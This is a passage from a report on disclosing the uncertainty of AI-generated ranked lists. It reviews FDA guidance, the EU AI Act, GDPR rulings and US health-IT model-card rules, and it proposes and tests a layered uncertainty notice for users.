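Only two of the experiments on uncertainty formats described here, the one with photographs and the one with e-mails, used a system-ranked list. Both attached a probability or a colour to each option. None tested a rank interval, a rank probability or a leading group, so the case for those formats rests on reasoning and on results for single predictions.

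People who confuse the height of a band with its width in a staffing forecast will probably do the same in a chart of tool scores, since the two charts look alike. Users' trust is less certain to carry over, because a range is still a forecast, while a system that puts four tools in first place may seem to have failed at the one thing the user wanted.

A rank interval also carries risks that a single prediction does not. Users may assume that every position in the interval is equally likely, or misjudge where the uncertainty comes from. In hiring, a recruiter might blame the candidate for a wide interval when the width reflects the system's uncertainty.

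A leading group seems the best starting point for the office, because it avoids both the probabilities and the chart that people misread. It also directs attention to a decision the office can make, whether any of the other three tools is a better buy than A. Its main weakness is that it hides how likely A is to be better than B, so the assistant should show the 74% and the size of the gap next to it. Nobody in these experiments used such a display, so designers would need to test it on users before assuming it works.

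## What regulators and laws require users to be told

The EU's AI Act and US medical rules do not cover sorting an office's post, so neither would require the assistant in the letter test to show the 74% or the leading group. But when a list ranks treatments, job applicants or products in an online shop, a rule may require disclosure of the procedure (how the system made the list and why an option stands where it does), the system's accuracy, the uncertainty of the particular output, or the limits of use.

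Accuracy and uncertainty are easy to confuse. Accuracy describes performance over many cases, as in "the first suggestion is right 80% of the time", while uncertainty applies to the particular list the user is looking at. A system with 80% accuracy may give one option a very high probability for one patient and give two options nearly equal probabilities for the next.

### FDA guidance on clinical decision support

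The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can count as a device. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from that definition if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
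3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), whose current version dates from January 29, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The criteria are law, but the guidance is non-binding, so a developer may satisfy the fourth criterion in some other way. The criteria don't impose a general duty to disclose, but software that fails any of them is a device subject to FDA oversight, which gives developers who want to avoid oversight a reason to disclose. The agency's commissioner presented the revision as a cut in unnecessary regulation, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*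 (2026) notes that it keeps many existing policies.

Under the third criterion, FDA accepts a prioritised list of options, such as treatments for an irregular heartbeat, as long as the developer does not intend it to replace or direct the clinician's judgement. Software that gives one specific diagnosis or treatment fails this criterion. But when only one option is clinically appropriate, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if the software meets all the other requirements. In one example, a program normally lists several possible diagnoses but may give a single one when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

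A developer relying on that example would have to know how improbable the alternatives are, and so would have to estimate the uncertainty of the order. If the six letter tools were diagnoses, B's 26% chance of being better than A would be far too high to leave B out. Yet FDA doesn't recommend showing the clinician this probability.

The more lenient treatment of lists rests on the assumption that a list leaves the choice open. This may be too optimistic, given that fingerprint examiners' errors followed the order of their candidates. Under the fourth criterion, FDA considers the risk of over-reliance greater when people have little time, so software for urgent decisions fails that criterion however well the developer documents it. But FDA doesn't treat the order of a list as a similar risk.

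### What clinicians should be able to review

Under the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, users and patients, and list the inputs with their quality requirements. A plain-language description should then cover three things:

- the general method, such as a meta-analysis or a statistical model
- the data, in enough detail for clinicians to judge whether those patients resemble their own and whether the developer used separate datasets for development and validation
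- the results of validation studies, including any groups of patients for whom performance is untested or highly variable

The output for each patient should also include relevant "knowns/unknowns", such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values.

These recommendations cover the procedure, accuracy and limits of use in some detail. Only the part on unknowns addresses the uncertainty of an individual output, and it covers just one source, missing information. A missing blood test is a reason to doubt an output, but the order of the options can still be uncertain when the record is complete.

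Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the agency's guidance, includes two example programs that rank treatments using published studies. The cancer drug program passes. It gives the basis of the ranking, the full study reports, the studies that best match the patient, and a short summary of each study's strength, such as the number of patients and whether they were randomised. The depression treatment program fails because it omits the full reports and doesn't identify the best-matching studies or the warnings from the drugs' labels. FDA doesn't mention how uncertain the ranking is in either example.

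A third program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but it still fails FDA's test, partly because clinicians can't see how those cases were distributed across sites, ethnic groups and levels of breast density. FDA is right not to treat the large number of cases as enough, since it doesn't show whether the results apply to a particular patient.

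Suppose a program ranks one drug above another because the first helped 168 of 200 patients and the second helped 165 of a separate 200. The program could follow every recommendation in the guidance by giving the studies, the numbers of patients and the basis of the ranking. The guidance doesn't recommend that it also calculate for clinicians the 95% interval for the difference between the drugs' success rates, which would run from about 6 percentage points in favour of the second drug to about 9 in favour of the first.

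The guidance leaves room to add it, though. FDA wants developers to put the information that matters most to the decision first, so that clinicians aren't overloaded. Whether the first two drugs are distinguishable is surely part of that information. FDA also notes that some developers may need usability testing to check whether clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation.

### The EU's AI Act

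The AI Act's main disclosure duties apply only to high-risk systems, which include software that evaluates job applicants or people's creditworthiness. Under Article 13, whoever develops such a system (the provider) must supply instructions for use to whoever uses it in their work (the deployer). According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 13*, these instructions must cover the system's capabilities and performance limitations, including its intended purpose and level of accuracy.

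The Act requires the provider to state the level of accuracy that it has tested and that "can be expected", along with foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Suppose a company tests ten versions of a system for ranking applicants and sells the one with the highest measured accuracy. Because of the winner's curse, that figure is probably higher than the accuracy an employer can expect. A strict reading would therefore require the company to correct the figure or test the system again on new cases. The Act doesn't mention this problem, so a regulator might not read it that way.

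Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the instructions for use to include, where applicable, information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, but it does not expressly require an interval or a probability for an individual output. Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, interpret their output correctly and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it.

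One could argue that nobody can interpret a first-place ranking correctly without knowing whether it might be due to chance. That seems the better reading, and the Act's preamble gives it some support, since according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72*, systems should be designed so that deployers can understand their strengths and limitations. But a provider could also argue that it had complied by stating the system's overall accuracy and warning against over-reliance.

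Even good instructions may not reach the person using the ranked list. Article 13 requires the provider to inform the deployer, which in hiring is the employer. Article 26 then requires the employer to follow the instructions and to assign oversight to people with suitable competence and training. A recruiter could have both without seeing any statement of uncertainty beside the names.

Applicants have a right to an explanation under Article 86. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* summarises it as covering the AI's role in a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the main elements of that decision. An applicant might learn that the software ranked her 11th and that the employer interviewed only the top ten. But she would have no express right to learn that her rank interval ran from 4th to 30th, although that might be her best argument against the decision.

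These duties are not yet fully in effect. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), now in force, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those embedded in products. The delay's effect on the right in Article 86 is less clear, because that article is in a different chapter from Articles 13 and 14 but the right still depends on the system being high-risk.

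### Why a full trace is not enough under data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to systems that rank people. Article 15 lets a person ask an organisation whether it has made a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. If it has, they are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

This rule may cover a ranked list even if a person makes the final decision. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a list of job applicants if recruiters nearly always take the names at the top. Evidence of how heavily users rely on a list could therefore help determine which rules apply to it.

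The Court explained what "meaningful information" requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on February 27, 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor credit risk. She asked how the assessment worked. The Court held that the company that made the assessment must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. If it claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

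The Court also held that providing a complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the automated process is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company that answered an applicant's request with a 40-step trace would therefore probably not comply with the law.

The Court suggested that an explanation could tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. An applicant might learn that two more years of experience would have moved her from 11th place to 8th, which is useful if she wants to contest the decision or apply again. But, like the masking test in the hiring experiment, this measures only how sensitive the ranking is to the input data, not how reliably the system identifies good employees or whether it can distinguish her from the person in 10th place.

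In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that would affect access requests and automated decisions. A designer should check the status of those proposals before relying on the details of the current text.

### Main parameters of online rankings

Three EU laws deal with rankings directly, and all of them concentrate on the procedure:

- The 2019 regulation on platforms and business users requires marketplaces and search engines to disclose the main parameters that determine ranking and the reasons for their relative importance. This mainly helps sellers understand where their products appear.
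- Consumer law, as amended in the same year, requires online marketplaces to give shoppers the main parameters and their relative importance.
- Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, together with any options users have to change them.

A marketplace could comply by explaining that it ranks products mainly by price, then by customer ratings and delivery time. None of the three laws requires it to report how accurate or certain the ranking is. This omission is smaller than it might seem, because a general list of products has no correct order to test the ranking against. Lawmakers were more concerned about hidden influences, such as payments for a higher position.

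The rules work less well when a site claims to identify the best product. If two vacuum cleaners have average ratings of 4.6 and 4.5 from a dozen customers each, a shopper who knows only that ratings matter most in the ranking can't tell that the order is weak evidence of which is better. The stated weights can also mislead, as the weight on admission test scores did in the ranking of computer science departments.

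In November 2025, the Commission proposed repealing the 2019 regulation, so its status also needs checking. The Digital Services Act and the consumer rules separately impose similar duties.

### The US model-card rule and its removal

A US rule for health records came closer to requiring a standard label. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the software that hospitals and doctors use for patient records, and its HTI-1 rule covered any predictive tool that a developer supplied as part of certified software. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes a broad definition of such tools, which includes models that learn from data and produce a prediction, classification or recommendation, and would therefore cover a tool that ranks likely diagnoses.

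Developers had until the end of 2024 to provide a set of facts about each tool, officially called source attributes and informally called a model card. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), these included the tool's output, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. Users had to be able to read them in plain language, on the screen or through a link. The rule also covered measures of the tool's validity and fairness. A letter from the California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to a nutrition label, the comparison that also inspired Ranking Facts.

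A doctor could learn from the model card how often the tool was right in testing and which patients it was unsuitable for, but the card had no entry for the uncertainty in a particular patient's list.

ONC's HTI-5 rule, published on October 28, 2026, ends all the source-attribute requirements when it takes effect on December 28, as Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports. ONC scaled back other proposed cuts, dropping 14 of its 60 certification criteria after proposing to drop 34. The American Hospital Association had asked it to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

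ONC relied partly on developers' reports that most clinical users engaged little with the cards, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. Low readership is a fair objection, but the reports came from companies that had to bear the cost of the rule, and the cards may also have gone unread because they were in the wrong place. A doctor with ten minutes for a patient has little reason to follow a link to a general description of a tool, while a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool has much more reason to read it.

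Developers may continue to publish the cards, and hospitals can require them in contracts. National Law Review says developers of predictive tools should check their remaining obligations under FDA rules and anti-discrimination law. Developers who want their software to stay outside the definition of a device still have a reason to disclose validation results and limitations, but from December 28 that reason comes from non-binding guidance, with no certification requirement to back it up.

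### The rules compared

| Rule | Who receives the information | Procedure | Accuracy | Uncertainty of this output | Limits of use | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance, fourth criterion | Clinicians | Yes | Yes | Partly: missing or unexpected inputs | Yes | Current but non-binding |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Deployers, such as employers | Partly | Yes | Not expressly | Yes | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
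| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by a decision | Yes | No | No | No | Effect of the postponement less clear |
| GDPR, Article 15 | People affected by an automated decision | Yes | No | No | No | Applies; changes proposed |
| EU platform and consumer rules | Sellers and shoppers | Yes | No | No | No | Repeal proposed for the 2019 regulation |
| HTI-1 model cards | Clinicians | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Removed from December 28, 2026 |

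The rules in the table require more information about how a ranking is made than about how certain it is. All of them cover the procedure at least partly, but none expressly requires the system to report how likely the order is to be right. The three sets of rules written for professional users also cover accuracy and limits of use.

Required disclosures depend largely on who receives them. Clinicians and employers have to decide whether to rely on a system, so they need to know how well it works and for which cases. Rules for applicants, borrowers and sellers are meant to help them understand or challenge a result, which lawmakers have mostly treated as a question of procedure. This seems a mistake for applicants at least, because someone who narrowly misses an interview has a stronger case for challenging the result if the system could not distinguish her from the people who got one.

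The gap is also partly practical, because a provider can describe a system's accuracy and limits once and reuse the text until the system changes, but has to calculate uncertainty afresh for each list. A law that just required a probability could do harm, since some systems would supply badly calibrated figures, as the coding agents did. A regulator could more safely require the number of cases behind a ranking and a statement of whether the data separate the first option from the second. For the letter test, that would take one line: "200 letters; A and B too close to separate."

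## Writing the notice and testing it with users

From that one line, the office would learn that the test can't separate A from B, but not what to do about it, how well A is likely to perform, or whether the result applies to a branch with more Spanish post. A fuller notice can cover these points in three layers, with the most useful information first.

### A notice in three layers

Beside the list, the assistant prints one sentence:

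> The test of 200 letters can't separate A, B, C and D, so price may decide.

A link under the sentence opens the second layer:

> - A got three more letters right than B. On all letters of this kind, A could be from 3 points worse to 6 points better. There is about a 74% chance that A is better.
> - A is clearly better than F and very probably better than E.
> - A scored 84%, but our best estimate of its true accuracy is 82% or 83%, because the winner of a close test has usually had some luck. The true figure could easily be 5 points higher or lower.
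> - Only 20 of the 200 letters were in Spanish. A sorted 12 of them correctly and B sorted 15. If Spanish makes up a larger share of your post, this test doesn't show which tool would suit you best.

The third layer is the 40-step trace. Each figure in the second layer links to the part of the execution log that produced it.

This order starts with the information most likely to change the decision and ends with the least likely. The first sentence bears directly on whether to pay double for A. It also suggests what to do, which some of the hospital staff couldn't tell from the uncertainty band. The figures matter to readers who want to compare A with the clerks, and the trace matters mainly to those who suspect a fault.

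Some evidence for layering comes from a different task, checking long answers written by a language model. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, interviewed 12 regular users of such models, who wanted to see the most doubtful points first and the details only on request. The researchers then built a tool that ranks the doubtful passages in an answer and explains each one when the user clicks on it. Eighteen people tried this tool and a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support, with five checks allowed for each. On average, they wasted 0.13 checks on passages without errors when using the tool, and 1.75 when using the labels. Even so, eight found the tool's explanations too long or repetitive, and one said, "if I feel there is too much, I just will not read it."

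In the same study, some participants ignored whatever the tool had not marked, and one said he would never have checked an unmarked sentence. A warning that applies to a particular user therefore shouldn't stay behind a link. If the branch manager enters 30% as the share of Spanish post, the assistant should replace the first sentence with "We tested only 20 Spanish letters, so this ranking may not hold for your post."

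### Why "results may vary" is not enough

"Results may vary" applies to every ranked list, so it can't help a user tell a close result from a clear one. Epoch AI's general warning has the same problem.

Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short passages of advice, most of them with a disclaimer. Average trust was 3.94 out of 5. Making the disclaimer bold or moving it to the top had no significant effect on how much people thought it had influenced them. One participant felt more confident because they took the disclaimer as a sign that the AI was aware of its limitations. The study is weak evidence because it was small and relied on people's own ratings. People rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when a passage had none, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 when it had one, so they probably can't report this influence accurately.

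A larger experiment was kinder to general disclaimers. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from a language model and answered again. One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify it. In another group, colours marked the words about which the model had been least certain. These are the results for the logic questions when the advice differed from a person's first answer:

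| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a general disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |

The disclaimer was the only change that significantly improved the ratio between the two columns (p = 0.04). It had no such effect on the estimates. Bo and colleagues also doubt that a fixed message would keep working after users had seen it many times. A reminder to verify is less useful for a ranking, because a user who rereads correct letter counts will find no error.

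### A notice for a clear leader

If the sentence about close results appeared beside every list, it would become a general disclaimer too. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of real-time warnings for users of ChatGPT and Claude, cites evidence that people's attention to security warnings declines as they see more of them. It recommends prioritizing consequential concerns and limiting repetition.

Suppose the office next asks the assistant to compare three programs that read the totals on scanned invoices. Program G reads 372 of 400 correctly, H reads 332 and J reads 320. G alone is right on 52 invoices and H alone on 12, so the 99% interval for G's lead over H runs from 5 to 15 points. The notice beside this list should be different:

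> G is clearly ahead. It read 372 of 400 invoices correctly, and the next best program read 332.

Leaving the space blank would be worse, because users couldn't tell a clear lead from an unchecked result. The second layer should still give the limits of use, since G's lead on printed invoices is no evidence of how well it handles handwritten ones.

The software should choose between the two notices by a fixed rule, such as whether the leading group has more than one member. *Adjust for Trust* gives some support for showing warnings selectively. In its experiments, reasons the AI might be wrong helped people more when shown only at moments of high trust than when shown every time. In one setting, people with high trust did worse when they always saw these reasons than when they never did. That system needed users to report their trust, whereas a ranking system can calculate from its own data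 when a warning is due.

### A test with two kinds of list

Sensible wording may still fail. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. They list one that displayed the AI's uncertainty, and it had no effect on this. A designer should therefore test the notice before release:

1. Recruit people who would use such lists at work, and randomly assign each of them to the old screen or the new one.
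2. Simulate the test results behind each list, so that the true quality of every option is known to the researcher but not to the participants.
3. Show everyone some lists with a clear leader and some without, in random order.
4. Make the first option more expensive than the second, and pay participants according to the value of their choice. A clear leader should be worth its extra price, and a narrow one should not.
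5. Let participants check before choosing, for instance by opening the details or asking for more test cases. Decide in advance what counts as a check.
6. Record which option each person chose and whether they checked first.

The price difference gives people a reason to check. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that when two sources of advice are equally good, it hardly matters which one people follow.

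Participants should not learn during the test whether they chose well. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a language model that always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. People who saw the correct answer after each conversation followed the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, people followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. An office that buys software gets little feedback of this kind, so giving it to test participants could make the notice look more effective than it is.

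In 20 of the experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people chose before seeing the advice and could then revise their choice. This design shows whether the advice changed their minds or merely matched what they already thought. But Bo and colleagues note that answering first makes people think harder, so the design would probably underestimate how often real users take the first option unchecked. A designer can measure both by using separate groups.

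### Reading the results

These invented figures show how often people took the first option without checking:

| Screen | Lists with a clear leader | Lists without one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Good new screen | 86% | 45% | 41 points |
| Bad new screen | 60% | 55% | 5 points |

With the good screen, people became much more careful where the order was uncertain and stayed almost as quick where it was clear. With the bad screen, they became more careful by 30 points on both kinds of list, because they learned to distrust the system but didn't learn which lists to be careful with. A designer who tested only lists without a clear leader would see a fall from 85% to 55% with the bad screen and might call it a success.

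The highlighted words in Bo and colleagues' experiment had an effect similar to that of the bad screen. The share of people who followed wrong advice fell by 18 percentage points, and the share who followed right advice fell by 14, although the second fall was not statistically significant.

Signal detection theory, a method for studying how people separate real signals from noise, has a measure for each kind of change. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use these formulas:

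$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

For the ranking test, $H$ can be the share of people who accept the first option without checking it when it is a clear leader, and $F$ the share who do so when it is not. $Z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. The sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well people distinguish lists with a clear leader from lists without one, and is zero if they treat both alike. The criterion, $c$, measures how much evidence people want before accepting the first option, and is lower when they accept more readily.

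| Screen | Sensitivity ($d'$) | Criterion ($c$) |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.25 | −1.16 |
| Good new screen | 1.21 | −0.48 |
| Bad new screen | 0.13 | −0.19 |

Both new screens raised the criterion, but only the good one raised sensitivity.

Guo and colleagues make a similar distinction between the loss from relying on advice too often or too rarely and the loss from relying on it in the wrong cases. Suppose half the lists have a clear leader, and a user handles a list well by taking a clear leader directly or by holding back when there isn't one. Users handle 52.5% of lists well with either the old screen or the bad one, and 70.5% with the good one. The bad screen nearly corrects how often people accept the first option, which cuts that part of the loss from 37.5 points to 7.5. But the loss from accepting in the wrong cases rises from 10 points to 40, so users gain nothing overall.

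### Why ratings would miss the difference

People usually rate their trust in a system, or their satisfaction with it, as a whole, so these ratings can't show whether they treat one list differently from another. If half the lists have a clear leader, people take the first option unchecked 87.5% of the time with the old screen, 65.5% with the good one and 57.5% with the bad one. If trust ratings followed these averages, the old screen would score highest.

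Real ratings can mislead in this way. Bo and colleagues' participants rated the advice as less helpful whenever it was changed, even when the change was a disclaimer that had improved their use of it on the logic questions. Raees and Papangelis likewise conclude that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately. Ratings can't replace the comparison between lists, but they are still worth collecting because people may stop using a screen they dislike.

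### Comprehension questions and sample size

After the choices, the designer can ask what people understood. For the letter list, useful questions include:

- Does the test show that A, B, C and D are equally good? (No, only that it can't separate them.)
- Could B come first if the office repeated the test on new letters? (Yes.)
- About how many of the next 100 letters should A sort correctly? (82 or 83. An answer of 74 means that the reader has confused the probability with the score.)
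- If 30% of your letters are in Spanish, which tool does this test show to be best? (It doesn't show this.)

Participants should answer with the notice in view, so that the questions test the wording rather than their memory. The designer also needs to set a pass mark beforehand, for example by deciding to rewrite any sentence that more than one reader in five misunderstands. That threshold is arbitrary, but setting it in advance makes it harder to adjust the standard to suit the answers. People can understand a warning and still ignore it, so correct answers alone don't show that the notice works.

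The number of participants depends on the smallest improvement worth finding. If each person sees one list of each kind, about 200 people per screen would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the gap from 5 points to 20. Showing each person more lists reduces the number of people needed, but the designer should average each person's choices before comparing screens. Bo and colleagues planned for 100 people per version, each answering two questions of each type.

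Small losses are much harder to detect. Confirming a fall from 90% to 86% in acceptance of clear leaders would take about 1,000 people per screen. A smaller test that finds no significant fall doesn't prove that the notice is harmless, so the designer should report the range of falls consistent with the data.

### Checks after release

A notice that works in a one-hour test may stop working once users get used to it. *Safety Nudges* calls for longer field trials for this reason. The system's logs can serve as such a trial if they record how often users show the behaviour measured in the test, with separate rates for lists with and without a clear leader. If the gap between the two rates shrinks from month to month, users are probably no longer reading the notice.

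The designer should also count how often each notice appears. If the sentence about a close result appears on nearly every list, the designer should test more cases, because users will soon become just as familiar with new wording. The designer should also check the notices on new cases. If options described as "clearly ahead" often lose their lead, the calculation behind the notice is wrong, perhaps because it treats related cases as separate.

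Users also need feedback, since Jones and colleagues found that people learned which model to follow only when they saw the correct answers. Three months after the purchase, the assistant could offer to score A on a new sample of the office's letters and show the result beside the original forecast.

### Common failures

| Failure | How it shows | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Users become cautious about everything | They check more on both kinds of list, and the gap stays the same | Add or strengthen the notice for clear leaders |
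| Nobody notices the sentence | Behaviour matches the old screen, and few people can find the answers | Move it next to the first option |
| Users take "too close to separate" to mean "equally good" | They fail the first comprehension question | Add the size of the possible gap |
| The notice reassures people | Trust rises, but users still take the first option unchecked in close lists | Replace general statements with specific figures |
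| An important limit is hidden | Branch users choose A without opening the details | Move the limit to the first layer for those users |
| The warning wears out | The gap shrinks over several months | Show it on fewer lists, or collect more data |
| The notice is wrong | "Clear" leaders lose their lead on new cases | Correct the calculation before changing the words |

### Busy users and experts

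Many busy people won't open the second layer, so the design puts the main point in one sentence. Bo and colleagues' results give some reason to keep it short. Their one-sentence disclaimer took people little extra time. A version that made people work out the recommended answer themselves nearly doubled the relative time they spent on the advice for the estimation task, without making them better at telling right advice from wrong.

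The layout can also help people who skip the sentence. If the assistant puts A, B, C and D in one block, sorted by price and without rank numbers, a user who reads nothing else still won't see A alone at the top. For expensive decisions, the system could add a short delay, though a delay on every list would probably annoy people more than it helped. In *Adjust for Trust*, making people with high trust wait ten seconds before deciding reduced their errors on science questions.

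Experts in the subject of a list need the notice too, although a statistician could work out most of the second layer from the log. Medical training did not prevent the doctors in *Adjust for Trust* from accepting the AI's wrong diagnoses. They accepted 26% of them when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. Trust was not randomly assigned, so other differences between those moments may explain part of the gap.

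Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found that people more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. They analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including some by dermatologists and colonoscopy specialists. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. Users were often too reluctant to change their minds, so a notice that only made such users more cautious would do harm. This is another reason to include lists with a clear leader in the test.

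Benk and Miller claim that experts are as susceptible as novices to a shift in the criterion. In their experiment, 290 people judged whether a set of words contained a given theme. AI recommendations shifted their criterion, making them readier to say yes, without significantly changing their overall accuracy. People who knew more about the task were better at it but had much the same criterion as everyone else. This doesn't show that the recommendations affected more and less knowledgeable people equally, and all the participants were lay people.

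There is little direct evidence about experts, since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. A hospital that wants to omit the notice for its specialists can give some of them the test with the old screen. If they already accept the top option when it clearly leads and check the list when the top options are close, they don't need the notice.
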